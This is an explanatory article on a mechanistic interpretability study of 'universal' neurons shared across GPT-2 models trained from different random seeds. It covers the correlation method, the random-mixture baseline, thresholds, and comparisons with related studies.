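# Universal neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

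## The question and the models compared

A universal neuron is a unit of a neural network that activates on the same text as close counterparts in separately trained networks. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining their internal parts. Researchers in this field usually study one trained model in detail, and their findings may not hold for another model, even one trained the same way.

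In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether neurons in one model have counterparts in models trained from different random seeds. They compared five replicas of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The replicas differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. About 1 to 5 percent of neurons had such a counterpart, depending on the model.

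Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and seven co-authors, most of them at MIT or the University of Cambridge, released the study as a preprint in January 2024. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version that June, with the same experiments but a differently worded conclusion. In the preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentage of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". The journal version omits that remark and reports only that 1 to 5 percent of neurons pass "a certain threshold". It also adds an appendix on why one might expect universal neurons to be easy to interpret.

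### Inside a feed-forward layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that keeps a list of numbers for each token (its internal state) and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. The neurons studied here are the hidden units of the MLP.

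Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the internal state at one token, after a rescaling step. The feed-forward part computes

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

Row $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ holds the input weights of neuron $j$. To get the neuron's pre-activation, $z$, the layer multiplies each number in $\mathbf{x}$ by the matching weight, sums the products and adds the neuron's bias, a constant from $\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}$. The function $\sigma$ then turns the pre-activation into the activation. All the models compared use GeLU, defined as $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Strongly positive pre-activations pass through almost unchanged (2 becomes 1.95), and strongly negative ones come out close to zero (−3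 becomes −0.004). GeLU's minimum is about −0.17.

Finally, the layer multiplies the neuron's output weights, column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$, by the activation and adds the product to the internal state. In GPT-2 medium, the internal state has 1,024 numbers, so each neuron has 1,024 input weights, one bias and 1,024 output weights. The input weights and bias determine which text activates the neuron, and the output weights determine how its activation affects the rest of the computation.

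GeLU acts on each neuron separately, which is the main reason to think that single neurons could be meaningful. Mixing a layer's pre-activations before applying GeLU would change the function the layer computes. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, however, because swapping neuron 12 with neuron 900, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. Neuron 12 in one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 12 in another, and finding a neuron's counterpart requires a search.

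### One neuron, several features

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the last token was a comma". In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, which includes the study as its third chapter, Gurnee calls a neuron monosemantic if it is dedicated to a single concept and polysemantic if it represents several. One neuron in GPT-2 medium is monosemantic because it activates, to a good approximation, if and only if the previous token contains a comma. A neuron that activated on French text, closing brackets in computer code and the names of chemicals would be polysemantic, and an observer would learn little from knowing it was active.

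The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting features share them. Suppose a layer has four neurons and must represent six features. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each feature can have its own pair, and each neuron then responds to three unrelated features. When one feature occurs alone, the two active neurons identify it. When two occur together, the code can fail, because the features on neurons 1–2 and 3–4 activate all four neurons, and so do the features on 1–3 and 2–4. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

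A second training run might produce a layer that tracks the same six features by the same scheme but assigns the pairs differently. Ignoring the order of the neurons, there are 30 possible assignments, and in half of them no neuron in the first layer has an exact match in the second. The two layers would carry the same information and do the same job, but a search for matching neurons could still find none.

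### Would two runs learn the same neuron?

The runs may still develop similar neurons. They share an architecture, training text and objective, so the features that help most with prediction should be the same in each. If one network dedicates a neuron to such a feature, the others may well do the same. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected the neurons that recur across runs to be mostly monosemantic. However, the random starting weights may lead each run to a different solution of equal quality, and under superposition, features share neurons in arbitrary ways.

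The general claim behind the study is the universality hypothesis, which Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in their 2020 essay *Zoom In* as the last of three claims they called speculative. As Gurnee and colleagues summarize it, the essay proposes that features are the basic unit of a neural network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in many different models. If the last claim is right, an explanation of one model's workings should carry over to others, and researchers could in time compile a "periodic table of neural circuits" to consult when they study a new model. If every model turns out differently, months of manual work on one model's small parts are hard to justify, and automated methods that monitor broader representations seem more worthwhile. Studies of small networks on toy tasks had already given mixed results, including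 cases in which more than one algorithm emerged for the same task.

"The same" can mean several things here, and the study separates four levels, modelled loosely on the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis:

- Functional universality concerns input and output: whether two networks make the same next-token predictions, for instance.
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps in between. Two transformers that both sort strings correctly may or may not use the same sorting procedure.
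- Representational universality concerns the information that the internal states contain, such as whether every network represents a token's position in the text.
- Implementation universality concerns the parts: whether individual components in different models, such as a neuron for French text, do the same specialised job.

Each of the four is a matter of degree, and models can be similar in one but not another. The two toy layers above agree on representation but may disagree completely on implementation. The study tests a narrow form of implementation universality: whether individual neurons activate on the same inputs across models. Models that score low on that test could therefore still be very similar at the other levels.

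The method of matching units one to one goes back to 2015, when Li, Yosinski and colleagues investigated whether separately trained image networks learn the same representations. According to Gurnee and colleagues, that line of work found that such networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them, and other comparisons of image networks reached conflicting conclusions. In 2023, however, Dravid and colleagues reported that many units recur across a range of vision models.

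Gurnee and colleagues chose to vary the seed because they assume it to be the smallest change, and so the most favourable condition for finding matching neurons. They list model size, architecture, the amount, order and content of the training data, the optimiser and fine-tuning as other dimensions along which universality might be measured. Two models that differ in size or training text normally differ in their starting weights as well, so any divergence the seed causes should still be present, along with divergence from the other changes. On that reasoning, the share of matching neurons across seeds is a rough upper bound on the share to expect across larger changes. This expectation could fail in a particular case, since nothing proves that a change of size or data can never bring two models' neurons closer together.

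### The GPT-2 models and their seeds

OpenAI published only one model of each GPT-2 size, so the study uses replicas from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Siddharth Karamcheti, Laurel Orr and colleagues there built a training codebase called Mistral (unrelated to the French company). Stanford CRFM (2021) released five small and five medium models, each trained from a different seed for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. The group also saved 610 checkpoints of each model's weights during training, which can be used to study when a neuron formed.

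The study includes Pythia-160M, a model by the research group EleutherAI, as a supporting case. It has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but differs in its training text and some design details.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Size of the internal state | 768 | 1,024 | 768 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Neurons in all | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
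| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Encoding of token position | Absolute | Absolute | Rotary |
| Dropout rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Stanford lists 124 million parameters for the small model and 355 million for the medium one, but the study's table lists 160 million and 410 million. The table probably counts one matrix twice. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into internal states and to turn the final state into token scores. Counting it twice adds about 39 million parameters to the small model and 51 million to the medium one, which is roughly the size of the gap. This discrepancy doesn't affect the neuron counts.

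Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists the medium models as Arwen, Beren, Celebrimbor, Durin and Eowyn, and the small ones as Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse. The study relabels each set a to e. Its neuron indices and most of its main plots refer to Arwen, and its additional results for the small size come from Alias.

These models are close but not exact replicas of GPT-2. Early runs kept crashing when values in the attention computation grew too large for 16-bit arithmetic, so Stanford CRFM computed that step in 32 bits and scaled the values down more in deeper layers. The group still warned that some finished runs might have "structural flaws", because a diagnostic value was noticeably lower in some than in others.

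The seed changed the starting weights. It should also have changed the dropout pattern, the random selection of values that are set to zero at each training step. Whether it changed the order of the training text matters for the upper-bound argument, because Gurnee and colleagues count data order as a separate dimension of variation and describe their subject as universality across initialisations.

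Stanford CRFM did not say whether the five models of each size saw the same text in the same order, but its code suggests that they most likely did not. Mistral runs on the standard training program of the software company Hugging Face. A contributor to the company's forum confirmed in the thread *Does masked language model training script does random shuffle on the dataset?* that this program always shuffles its training data. According to documentation quoted in another thread, *Set_seed and training argument's data_seed*, the shuffling uses the run's main seed unless the user sets a second one. The example log in Stanford CRFM's *Training*, from a demonstration run of June 2021, shows one seed and no second setting. If the order did differ, the comparison varies a little more than the starting weights, and models that also shared their data order might match somewhat better than the study's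 figures suggest.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the models' activations on 100 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large mixed corpus that includes abstracts of medical papers. Pythia-160M trained on other text from the Pile, while the ten GPT-2 models trained on web pages from OpenWebText. Kinds of writing that are common in the Pile but scarce in OpenWebText therefore carry more weight in the neurons' scores than they did in the GPT-2 models' training.

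## Measuring whether two neurons respond to the same text

To compare neurons across models, Gurnee and colleagues ran every model on the same 100 million tokens of text, split into contexts of 512 tokens. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so its activations form a list of 100 million numbers. The same position in any two neurons' lists corresponds to the same token, even if the neurons belong to different models. The researchers correlated the list of each neuron in model a with the list of every neuron in model b and kept the highest correlation as that neuron's best match. They repeated this with models c, d and e in place of b.

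The lists line up only if all the models divide the text into the same tokens. The five GPT-2 models do, but models from different families often don't, which the study describes as an obstacle to comparing them.

Gurnee and colleagues left out padding (filler that brings short texts up to the full length), new-line tokens, and the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of each context. They gave no reason, but including the beginning-of-sequence token would distort the results, because it would make up roughly one token in 512 and some neurons have very large activations on it. If two neurons both reached 30 on that token and otherwise fluctuated independently around zero with variance 1, they would correlate at about 0.64 even though their activations on the actual text were unrelated.

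The context length also limits what the measurement can detect. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time, but the measurement uses contexts of 512, so it would probably miss a neuron that responds mainly to positions in the second half of a full context.

### The Pearson correlation on six tokens

The study uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Write $x_t$ for the activation of a neuron in model a at token $t$, $y_t$ for that of a neuron in model b, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their averages over all tokens. The correlation is

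$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. Take two invented neurons that respond to commas, on a text of six tokens:

| Token | $x$ | $y$ | $x - \bar{x}$ | $y - \bar{y}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| bought | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| pears | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
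| , | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| plums | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| , | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons have an average activation of 1. The products of their deviations from this average sum to 10, and the squared deviations sum to 14 for the first neuron and 8 for the second, so the correlation is $10/\sqrt{14 \times 8}$, or about 0.94. A third neuron that activates at 6 on "bought" and at 0 elsewhere would correlate with the first at about −0.29.

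More than half of the sum of 10 comes from the first comma. Pearson correlation gives the most weight to tokens on which both neurons are far from their averages, so a few strong activations can outweigh a lot of ordinary text. It also does not depend on scale, so the result would still be 0.94 if every activation of the second neuron were ten times larger. This is useful for comparing separately trained models, because one model may use large activations with small output weights where another does the reverse.

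If a neuron's activation never changed, the denominator of the Pearson correlation would be zero. The Pearson function in PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.regression.pearson_correlation* sets a small minimum for the denominator, so such a neuron scores 0.

### Computing the correlations without storing the activations

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two medium models over 100 million tokens involves about 19.7 trillion activations. At 2 bytes each, they would take up about 39 terabytes. Both versions of the study give the figure as "36 petabytes", which would require over 1,800 bytes per activation. This looks like a slip for terabytes, since 39 trillion bytes is 36 terabytes when a terabyte is counted as $2^{40}$ bytes. At 4 bytes each, the precision the study lists for the GPT-2 models, the activations would take up about 79 terabytes.

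Either amount is impractical for a calculation that needs each activation only once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used a streaming algorithm, which processes the text in pieces and keeps only running totals. It relies on another form of the same formula, where $n$ is the number of tokens:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

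This version needs five totals for a pair of neurons: the sum of each neuron's activations, the sum of each neuron's squared activations, and the sum of the products of their activations. In the six-token example, each neuron's activations sum to 6, the squares sum to 20 for one neuron and 14 for the other, and the products sum to 16. The numerator is then $16 - 6 = 10$, as before, and the terms under the roots are $20 - 6 = 14$ and $14 - 6 = 8$. The program can compute the totals for the first three tokens, discard those activations, and then add the totals for the last three.

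The sums and sums of squares for all neurons fit in four vectors, two for each model, with one entry per neuron. At 4 bytes per entry, these take up less than 2 megabytes. The products need a matrix with a row for every neuron in one model and a column for every neuron in the other. This matrix has about 9.7 billion entries and takes up about 39 gigabytes, a thousandth of the space that the stored activations would need. Its size does not depend on the number of tokens.

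Streaming reduces the storage but not the arithmetic, which still takes 9.7 billion multiplications per token, or nearly $10^{18}$ over the whole text for one pair of models. Storage and arithmetic both grow with the square of the number of neurons in each model. The matrix takes 5.4 gigabytes for GPT-2 small, but would take about 155 for two models with twice as many neurons as GPT-2 medium. The study cites the amount of computation these pairwise correlations require as a reason why larger models are hard to compare.

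Rounding can also make the calculation inaccurate. A 4-byte number holds about seven significant digits, so once a running total is large enough, adding the product from a single token no longer changes it. Summing each batch of text separately and then adding that sum to the total largely avoids this, as does using 8-byte entries, though they double the size of the matrix.

### How GeLU affects the correlation

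The correlation depends heavily on whether it is computed from values before or after GeLU. For example, two neurons in different models might respond to the same rare feature, with pre-activations that average −2 on most tokens and +5 on the 1 percent of tokens where the feature is present. Each neuron also has independent random noise with variance 1.

The correlation is then the variance the neurons share divided by the total variance of either one. Before GeLU, the shared variance comes from the jump of 7 on 1 percent of tokens, and equals $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 7^2$, or about 0.485. The noise adds 1, for a total variance of about 1.485, so the correlation is about 0.33. Both neurons reliably detect the same feature, but their correlation is low because noise on the other 99 percent of tokens accounts for most of the variance.

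GeLU removes most of that noise. It maps pre-activations around −2 to activations close to zero, which reduces the variance from 1 to about 0.008. On the 1 percent of tokens with the feature, the activations still average about 5 and keep their noise, but there are few such tokens. The shared variance is now about 0.253 and the total about 0.270, which gives a correlation of about 0.93.

Gurnee and colleagues define their correlations over activations, which are computed after GeLU, rather than over pre-activations. This is sensible because later layers receive only the activation, so differences between two neurons that GeLU mostly removes have almost no effect on the rest of either model's computation.

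The benefit depends on the neurons' values before GeLU. If both neurons in the example are shifted up by 5, so that they average +3 on ordinary text and +10 on the feature, GeLU passes almost everything through, and their correlation after it is only about 0.32. This is far lower than before the shift, although the neurons detect the same feature just as reliably. Correlating activations therefore favours neurons that stay below zero on most text and rise well above it on a few tokens. This bias matters when interpreting the skew and kurtosis of the neurons that pass the test.

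### What a high or low correlation can miss

A correlation of 0.9 doesn't establish that two neurons respond to the same set of features. Suppose two polysemantic neurons both activate at 5 on commas, which make up 1 percent of tokens. One also activates at 5 on the names of chemicals and the other on French text, each on a different 0.1 percent of tokens, and both are zero everywhere else. They correlate at about 0.91, although they share only one of their two features. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that the near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model may similarly agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

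Conversely, scores fall when two models divide features differently among their neurons. If a neuron in model a responds to both commas and semicolons, while model b has a separate neuron for each, the best match is about 0.70, assuming the two marks are equally common and produce equal activations. If model b instead splits the response equally among four neurons, the best match falls to about 0.49. The sum of those four neurons' activations would exactly match the original neuron's, but the study compares neurons one at a time. Two neurons that each respond to three equally common features and share two of them would score about 0.67. Superposition should therefore produce many such partial matches.

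Other measures also have problems. Rank correlation replaces each activation with its position in the order from lowest to highest, so a few extreme values can't dominate. This is a disadvantage for sparse neurons. The two neurons in the GeLU example would have a rank correlation of only about 0.03, because 99 percent of the ranks reflect noise. Another measure divides the number of tokens on which both neurons are active by the number on which at least one is. The result depends on the cutoff chosen for "active", so the same two neurons score about 0.19 with a cutoff of zero and about 0.99 with a cutoff of 2. Mutual information, which measures how much one value helps predict another, can detect nonlinear relationships, but estimating it for billions of pairs requires keeping more than one running total per pair.

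Pearson correlation can be negative, and the study takes the highest value rather than the largest absolute value. A neuron in model b that was active exactly where a neuron in model a was inactive would have a correlation of −1 and would not count as a match, even though the two would carry the same information. This is the right result for neurons that should specialise in the same inputs.

All of these measures compare when neurons are active, not how they affect the rest of the model. Two neurons that respond to commas could correlate perfectly even if their output weights were unrelated, with one raising the probability of "and" and the other controlling an attention head in the next layer.

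The amount of text also matters. For well-behaved data, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0001 for 100 million tokens. The error is larger for neurons that are rarely active, because the result then depends on a few tokens. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 100 times in the study's text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to Stanford's small models, using 5 million tokens from a version of the Pile. Such a feature would appear about five times in that sample, and the paper lists the small sample as a limitation. For common features, 5 million tokens should be plenty.

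### Best match, one-to-one matching and the choice of layers

Taking each neuron's best match allows several neurons in model a to share one partner in model b. A one-to-one matching would pair each neuron in model a with a different neuron in model b, usually in whatever way gives the highest total correlation. The two methods can disagree sharply when a model contains near-duplicates, as in this invented case, where neurons a1 and a2 both resemble b1:

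| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Scoring each neuron by its best match gives a1 a score of 0.90 and a2 a score of 0.85, both with b1. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total matches a1 to b2 and a2 to b1, which sums to 1.25, while the alternative sums to 1.00. This pairing lowers a1's score from 0.90 to 0.40, even though b1 closely resembles a1.

Near-duplicates are common among the universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues often found several that respond to the same word or word fragment, and they counted 105 that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. One-to-one matching would penalise some neurons whenever model a had more copies of a detector than model b. Best matching avoids this but inflates the count, since ten copies of one detector in model a can all be universal because of a single neuron in model b. The share of universal neurons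 is thus the share of model a's neurons that have a close counterpart somewhere in the other models. It doesn't show how many distinct features the models share, or what proportion of the two networks could be matched neuron by neuron.

Best matching is also asymmetric. The best match for a1 is b1, but the best match for b1 could be a duplicate of a1, so counting from model b could give a different total. A stricter rule would keep only pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match, but it would again exclude most duplicates. Best matching takes far less computation than one-to-one matching. It needs only the largest entry in each row of the correlation matrix, while the standard exact algorithms for the best one-to-one pairing take time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

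Gurnee and colleagues searched all layers of the other model, so a neuron in layer 3 could match one in layer 20. They found that best matches tend to be at similar depths, and suggested that researchers studying larger models could correlate only neurons in adjacent layers. For two 24-layer models, comparing each layer with the layer at the same depth and its immediate neighbours would cover 70 of the 576 layer pairs. This would shrink the matrix of products from 39 to about 4.7 gigabytes and reduce the arithmetic by the same factor.

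The shortcut would miss any counterpart that formed several layers earlier or later, and it would need a rule for models with different numbers of layers. The evidence for it covers every neuron, including the many whose best match is poor, so it doesn't show how often a close match lies in a distant layer. A full search on a pair of small models could measure how many close matches the shortcut misses before anyone used it on larger models.

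A full search over 98,304 candidates will turn up one that correlates to some extent even with a neuron that has no real counterpart, so the study subtracts a rotated baseline from each best match's correlation before applying its threshold of 0.5.

Each neuron in model a then has four scores, one for each of the other models. Gurnee and colleagues average them, while Nandan and colleagues keep them separate and obtain four sets of universal neurons. A neuron that scored 0.8 against model b and 0.3 against each of the other three would average 0.425, which is too low to count as universal for Gurnee and colleagues, but it would be in one of Nandan and colleagues' four sets.

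## Counting universal neurons: the baseline and the threshold

A neuron's highest correlation can be fairly high even if the neuron has no real counterpart. How high depends on how much its correlations with unrelated neurons vary. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the largest of the 98,304 correlations for a neuron in GPT-2 medium will be about 0.44. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it will be about 0.22.

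Both models process the same text, and most of this scatter arises because many of their neurons respond slightly to the same broad properties, such as whether the text is computer code or whether the token is a punctuation mark. Two neurons with quite different functions can therefore correlate at 0.2 or 0.3. Sampling error contributes almost nothing, since it is only about 0.0001 over 100 million tokens.

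### Random mixtures as a baseline

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how well a neuron in model a would match another model if single neurons had no special role in that other model. They took the activations of every neuron in one layer of the other model, a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ with one row per neuron and one column per token, and multiplied it by a square matrix $\mathbf{R}$ of random Gaussian numbers. For GPT-2 medium, each row of the product is a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all 4,096 neurons in the layer. They correlated the neuron in model a with each of these sums and kept the highest correlation, which is the neuron's rotated baseline.

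A rotation turns a set of axes without changing lengths or angles. A large random Gaussian matrix approximately rotates and uniformly rescales, because its rows are nearly equal in length and nearly at right angles to each other. The rescaling doesn't affect Pearson correlation. The 4,096 mixtures contain essentially the same information as the 4,096 neurons, but no single mixture corresponds to a single neuron.

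The comparison tests whether neurons form a privileged basis, meaning axes that the architecture encourages features to align with. GeLU could have this effect because it acts on each neuron separately. Without such an effect, a neuron in model a would match random mixtures of another model's neurons about as well as it matches the individual neurons.

Two hypothetical layers illustrate how the baseline behaves. In the first, the 4,096 neurons have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other, and one is an exact copy of a neuron in model a, so the best match is 1.00. The copy is only a small part of each mixture, so a typical mixture's correlation with the original neuron is about 0.016 in absolute value, and the best of the 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.06.

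In the other layer, no neuron specialises in computer code, but 10 percent of each neuron's variance reflects whether the text is code, and the rest is independent across neurons. A neuron in model a that responds only to code would correlate at about 0.32 with each neuron in this layer. Its best correlation with a random mixture of them would be about 0.77, because a few mixtures add up the code signal from many neurons while the rest of the activations largely cancel. Even if only 1 percent of each neuron's variance reflected code, the best mixture would reach about 0.34. So the rotated baseline is high for neurons that respond to something that many neurons in the other model's layer also respond to slightly.

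### Excess correlation

For neuron $i$ in model a and another model $m$, write $B_m$ for the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in $m$, and $R_m$ for its highest correlation with any random mixture from $m$. The excess correlation of the neuron, written $\varrho_i$, is the difference between the two, averaged over models b, c, d and e:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{(B_b - R_b) + (B_c - R_c) + (B_d - R_d) + (B_e - R_e)}{4}$$

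Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Take two invented neurons, P and Q, with the same average best match:

| Other model | P: best match | P: baseline | P: difference | Q: best match | Q: baseline | Q: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| d | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
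| e | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Only P counts as universal, although P and Q have equally close counterparts in the other models. Random mixtures of neurons already match Q fairly well, so its counterparts are weaker evidence that a single neuron does the same job in each model.

Excess correlation measures how far single neurons outperform mixtures, so it can rank a looser match above a closer one. A neuron with a best match of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.05 passes, while one with a best match of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.45 fails. Yet the first shares only 36 percent of its variance with its match (the square of the correlation), and the second shares 81 percent. A neuron whose baseline is 0.5 or higher can never pass, even if every other model contains an exact copy of it.

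Anyone repeating the count must also decide which layers to mix. The definition refers to "all neurons in a particular layer", and the study's formula takes the maximum over the other model's mixtures without listing their layers. If the mixtures came from only one layer, the baseline would be a maximum over 4,096 mixtures, compared with a maximum over 98,304 neurons. For normally distributed values, the largest of 4,096 lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 98,304 about 4.4. The baseline would then be about a sixth too low because it was taken over fewer values, and more neurons would pass.

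### How many neurons pass

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in model a have an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues give only percentages for the other two models, so the counts below are approximate.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.23% as stated, 1.27% by division |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
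| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 465 | 1.26% |

Both versions of the study give 1.23 percent for GPT-2 medium, which would be about 1,209 neurons, 44 fewer than the count they report. The mismatch is too small to affect any conclusion. The rounded "1 to 5 percent" in the abstract covers all three models. GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, although it has only a little over a third as many neurons in total.

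### Agreement across seeds and depths

An average over four models could hide large differences between them. To check, Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's best correlation with each of the four other models and subtracted the lowest of these four values from the highest. Using raw correlations, without subtracting the baseline, the gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons in GPT-2 medium and 0.105 over the universal ones. A neuron with a close match in one of the other models therefore usually has a similarly close match in the rest.

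The averages do not rule out exceptions, and the definition excludes some of them from the universal group, since a neuron with a good match in only one model rarely averages above 0.5. The small gap over all neurons avoids that problem, but most neurons match poorly in every model, and four poor matches can easily have similar scores.

The gap also indicates how much the classification depends on which seeds Stanford trained. The highest and lowest of four values from a normal distribution lie about two standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of 0.105 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 between models. An average of four such values would then shift by about 0.025 if Stanford had trained four different seeds. Neurons well above 0.5 would still count as universal, but those near 0.5 could be reclassified.

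The depths of the matches provide another check, since the search covered every layer. For each layer of model a, Gurnee and colleagues computed the share of neurons whose best match lay in each layer of another model, then averaged over the four other models. If depth didn't matter, each of the 24 layers in GPT-2 medium would receive about 4 percent of the matches. Instead, the best matches concentrated at similar depths, and they concluded that neurons perform computations specific to their depth.

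That conclusion needs some care, because most of these neurons have no close counterpart. Two models' internal states at the same depth may hold similar information, such as word identity early on and candidate next tokens later. A neuron in layer 3 would then correlate best with a neuron in the other model's layer 3, even if no neuron there did the same job. The depth pattern is therefore good evidence that the models process text in a similar order, but weaker evidence that individual neurons correspond. Depth also matters for the baseline, because mixtures from a layer at the wrong depth would correlate less with the neuron and make its excess correlation look too large.

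### How far the share depends on the cut-off

Nothing about the data makes 0.5 the natural place to draw the line. Gurnee and colleagues write that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal, and the journal version adds curves showing how the number of neurons falls as the cut-off rises. Nandan and colleagues published the shares for three cut-offs in GPT-2 small, at three points in training:

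| Training step | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At step 300,000, these shares correspond to about 4,180 neurons at a cut-off of 0.4, 2,100 at 0.5 and 890 at 0.6. The share at 0.4 is 4.7 times the share at 0.6, a larger ratio than the one between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium at a fixed cut-off.

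A statement such as "5 percent of neurons are universal" therefore means little without its cut-off. Comparisons at the same cut-off depend less on which cut-off is chosen. The share of neurons that pass at 0.4 is 4.7 to 4.8 times the share that pass at 0.6 at all three checkpoints, so the share grows slowly during training whichever cut-off is used. At every cut-off in the table, at least 88 percent of neurons fall short, so the finding that most neurons have no close counterpart doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5.

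### Different definitions of a match

Nandan and colleagues studied the same five small models as Gurnee and colleagues and used the same kind of random mixing, but found that 5.71 percent of neurons were universal, compared with 4.16 percent in the earlier study. One difference is that Nandan and colleagues compared model a with each other model separately instead of averaging the four scores.

Scoring pairs separately should raise the share of neurons counted as universal. Far more neurons lie just below the cut-off than just above it, so variation in scores between models moves more neurons up past the cut-off than down past it. The effect is probably small. If a neuron's scores vary by about 0.05, as the gap in GPT-2 medium suggests, and the share roughly halves for every 0.1 added to the cut-off, separate scoring would raise the share from 4.16 percent to only about 4.4 percent.

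The checkpoint can't explain the rest, because the share grows during training and measuring the models after 300,000 of their 400,000 steps should give a lower figure than measuring the finished models. That leaves the text and the details of the calculation. Nandan and colleagues used a much smaller sample, from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, and the two groups may have built their baselines differently. Neither group isolated these factors. The two counts differ by one and a half percentage points on the same family of models, which is a fair indication of how much such choices matter.

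A third definition has no cut-off. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched for Rosetta Neurons, a term Dravid and others introduced in 2023 for neurons with similar activation patterns in separately trained models. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they compute Pearson correlations between all the neurons of two models, but they count a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

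| | Models compared | Rule for a match | Comparison case | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Five seeds of the same model | Excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over four models | Random mixtures of a layer | 100 million |
| Nandan and colleagues | Five seeds of GPT-2 small | Excess correlation above 0.5, for each pair of models | Random mixtures of a layer | 5 million |
| Dravid and colleagues | Models of similar size from different families | Each neuron is the other's best match | Untrained networks, and trained ones with misaligned inputs | About 10 million |

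Mutual matching excludes most near-duplicates but sets no minimum correlation, so a loose match can count if neither neuron has a better one. The baselines also differ, since random mixtures test whether single neurons match better than combinations of neurons, while untrained networks test whether the matching procedure produces pairs when there is nothing to find. Dravid and colleagues found only a marginal number of matches between untrained networks, and that number didn't rise systematically with network size. Because of these differences in method, their counts can't be compared directly with the GPT-2 percentages, but their trend with model size can help with the puzzle of GPT-2 small.

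### Model size and the high share in GPT-2 small

Gurnee and colleagues called the 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small "rather surprising". The distributions of correlations in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M are almost identical, and GPT-2 small is the outlier. The researchers suggested that the number of universal neurons may fall as models grow, noting that Bills and colleagues observed in 2023 that larger models have fewer neurons with good explanations in plain language. They left the question open because they did not have more models trained from several seeds.

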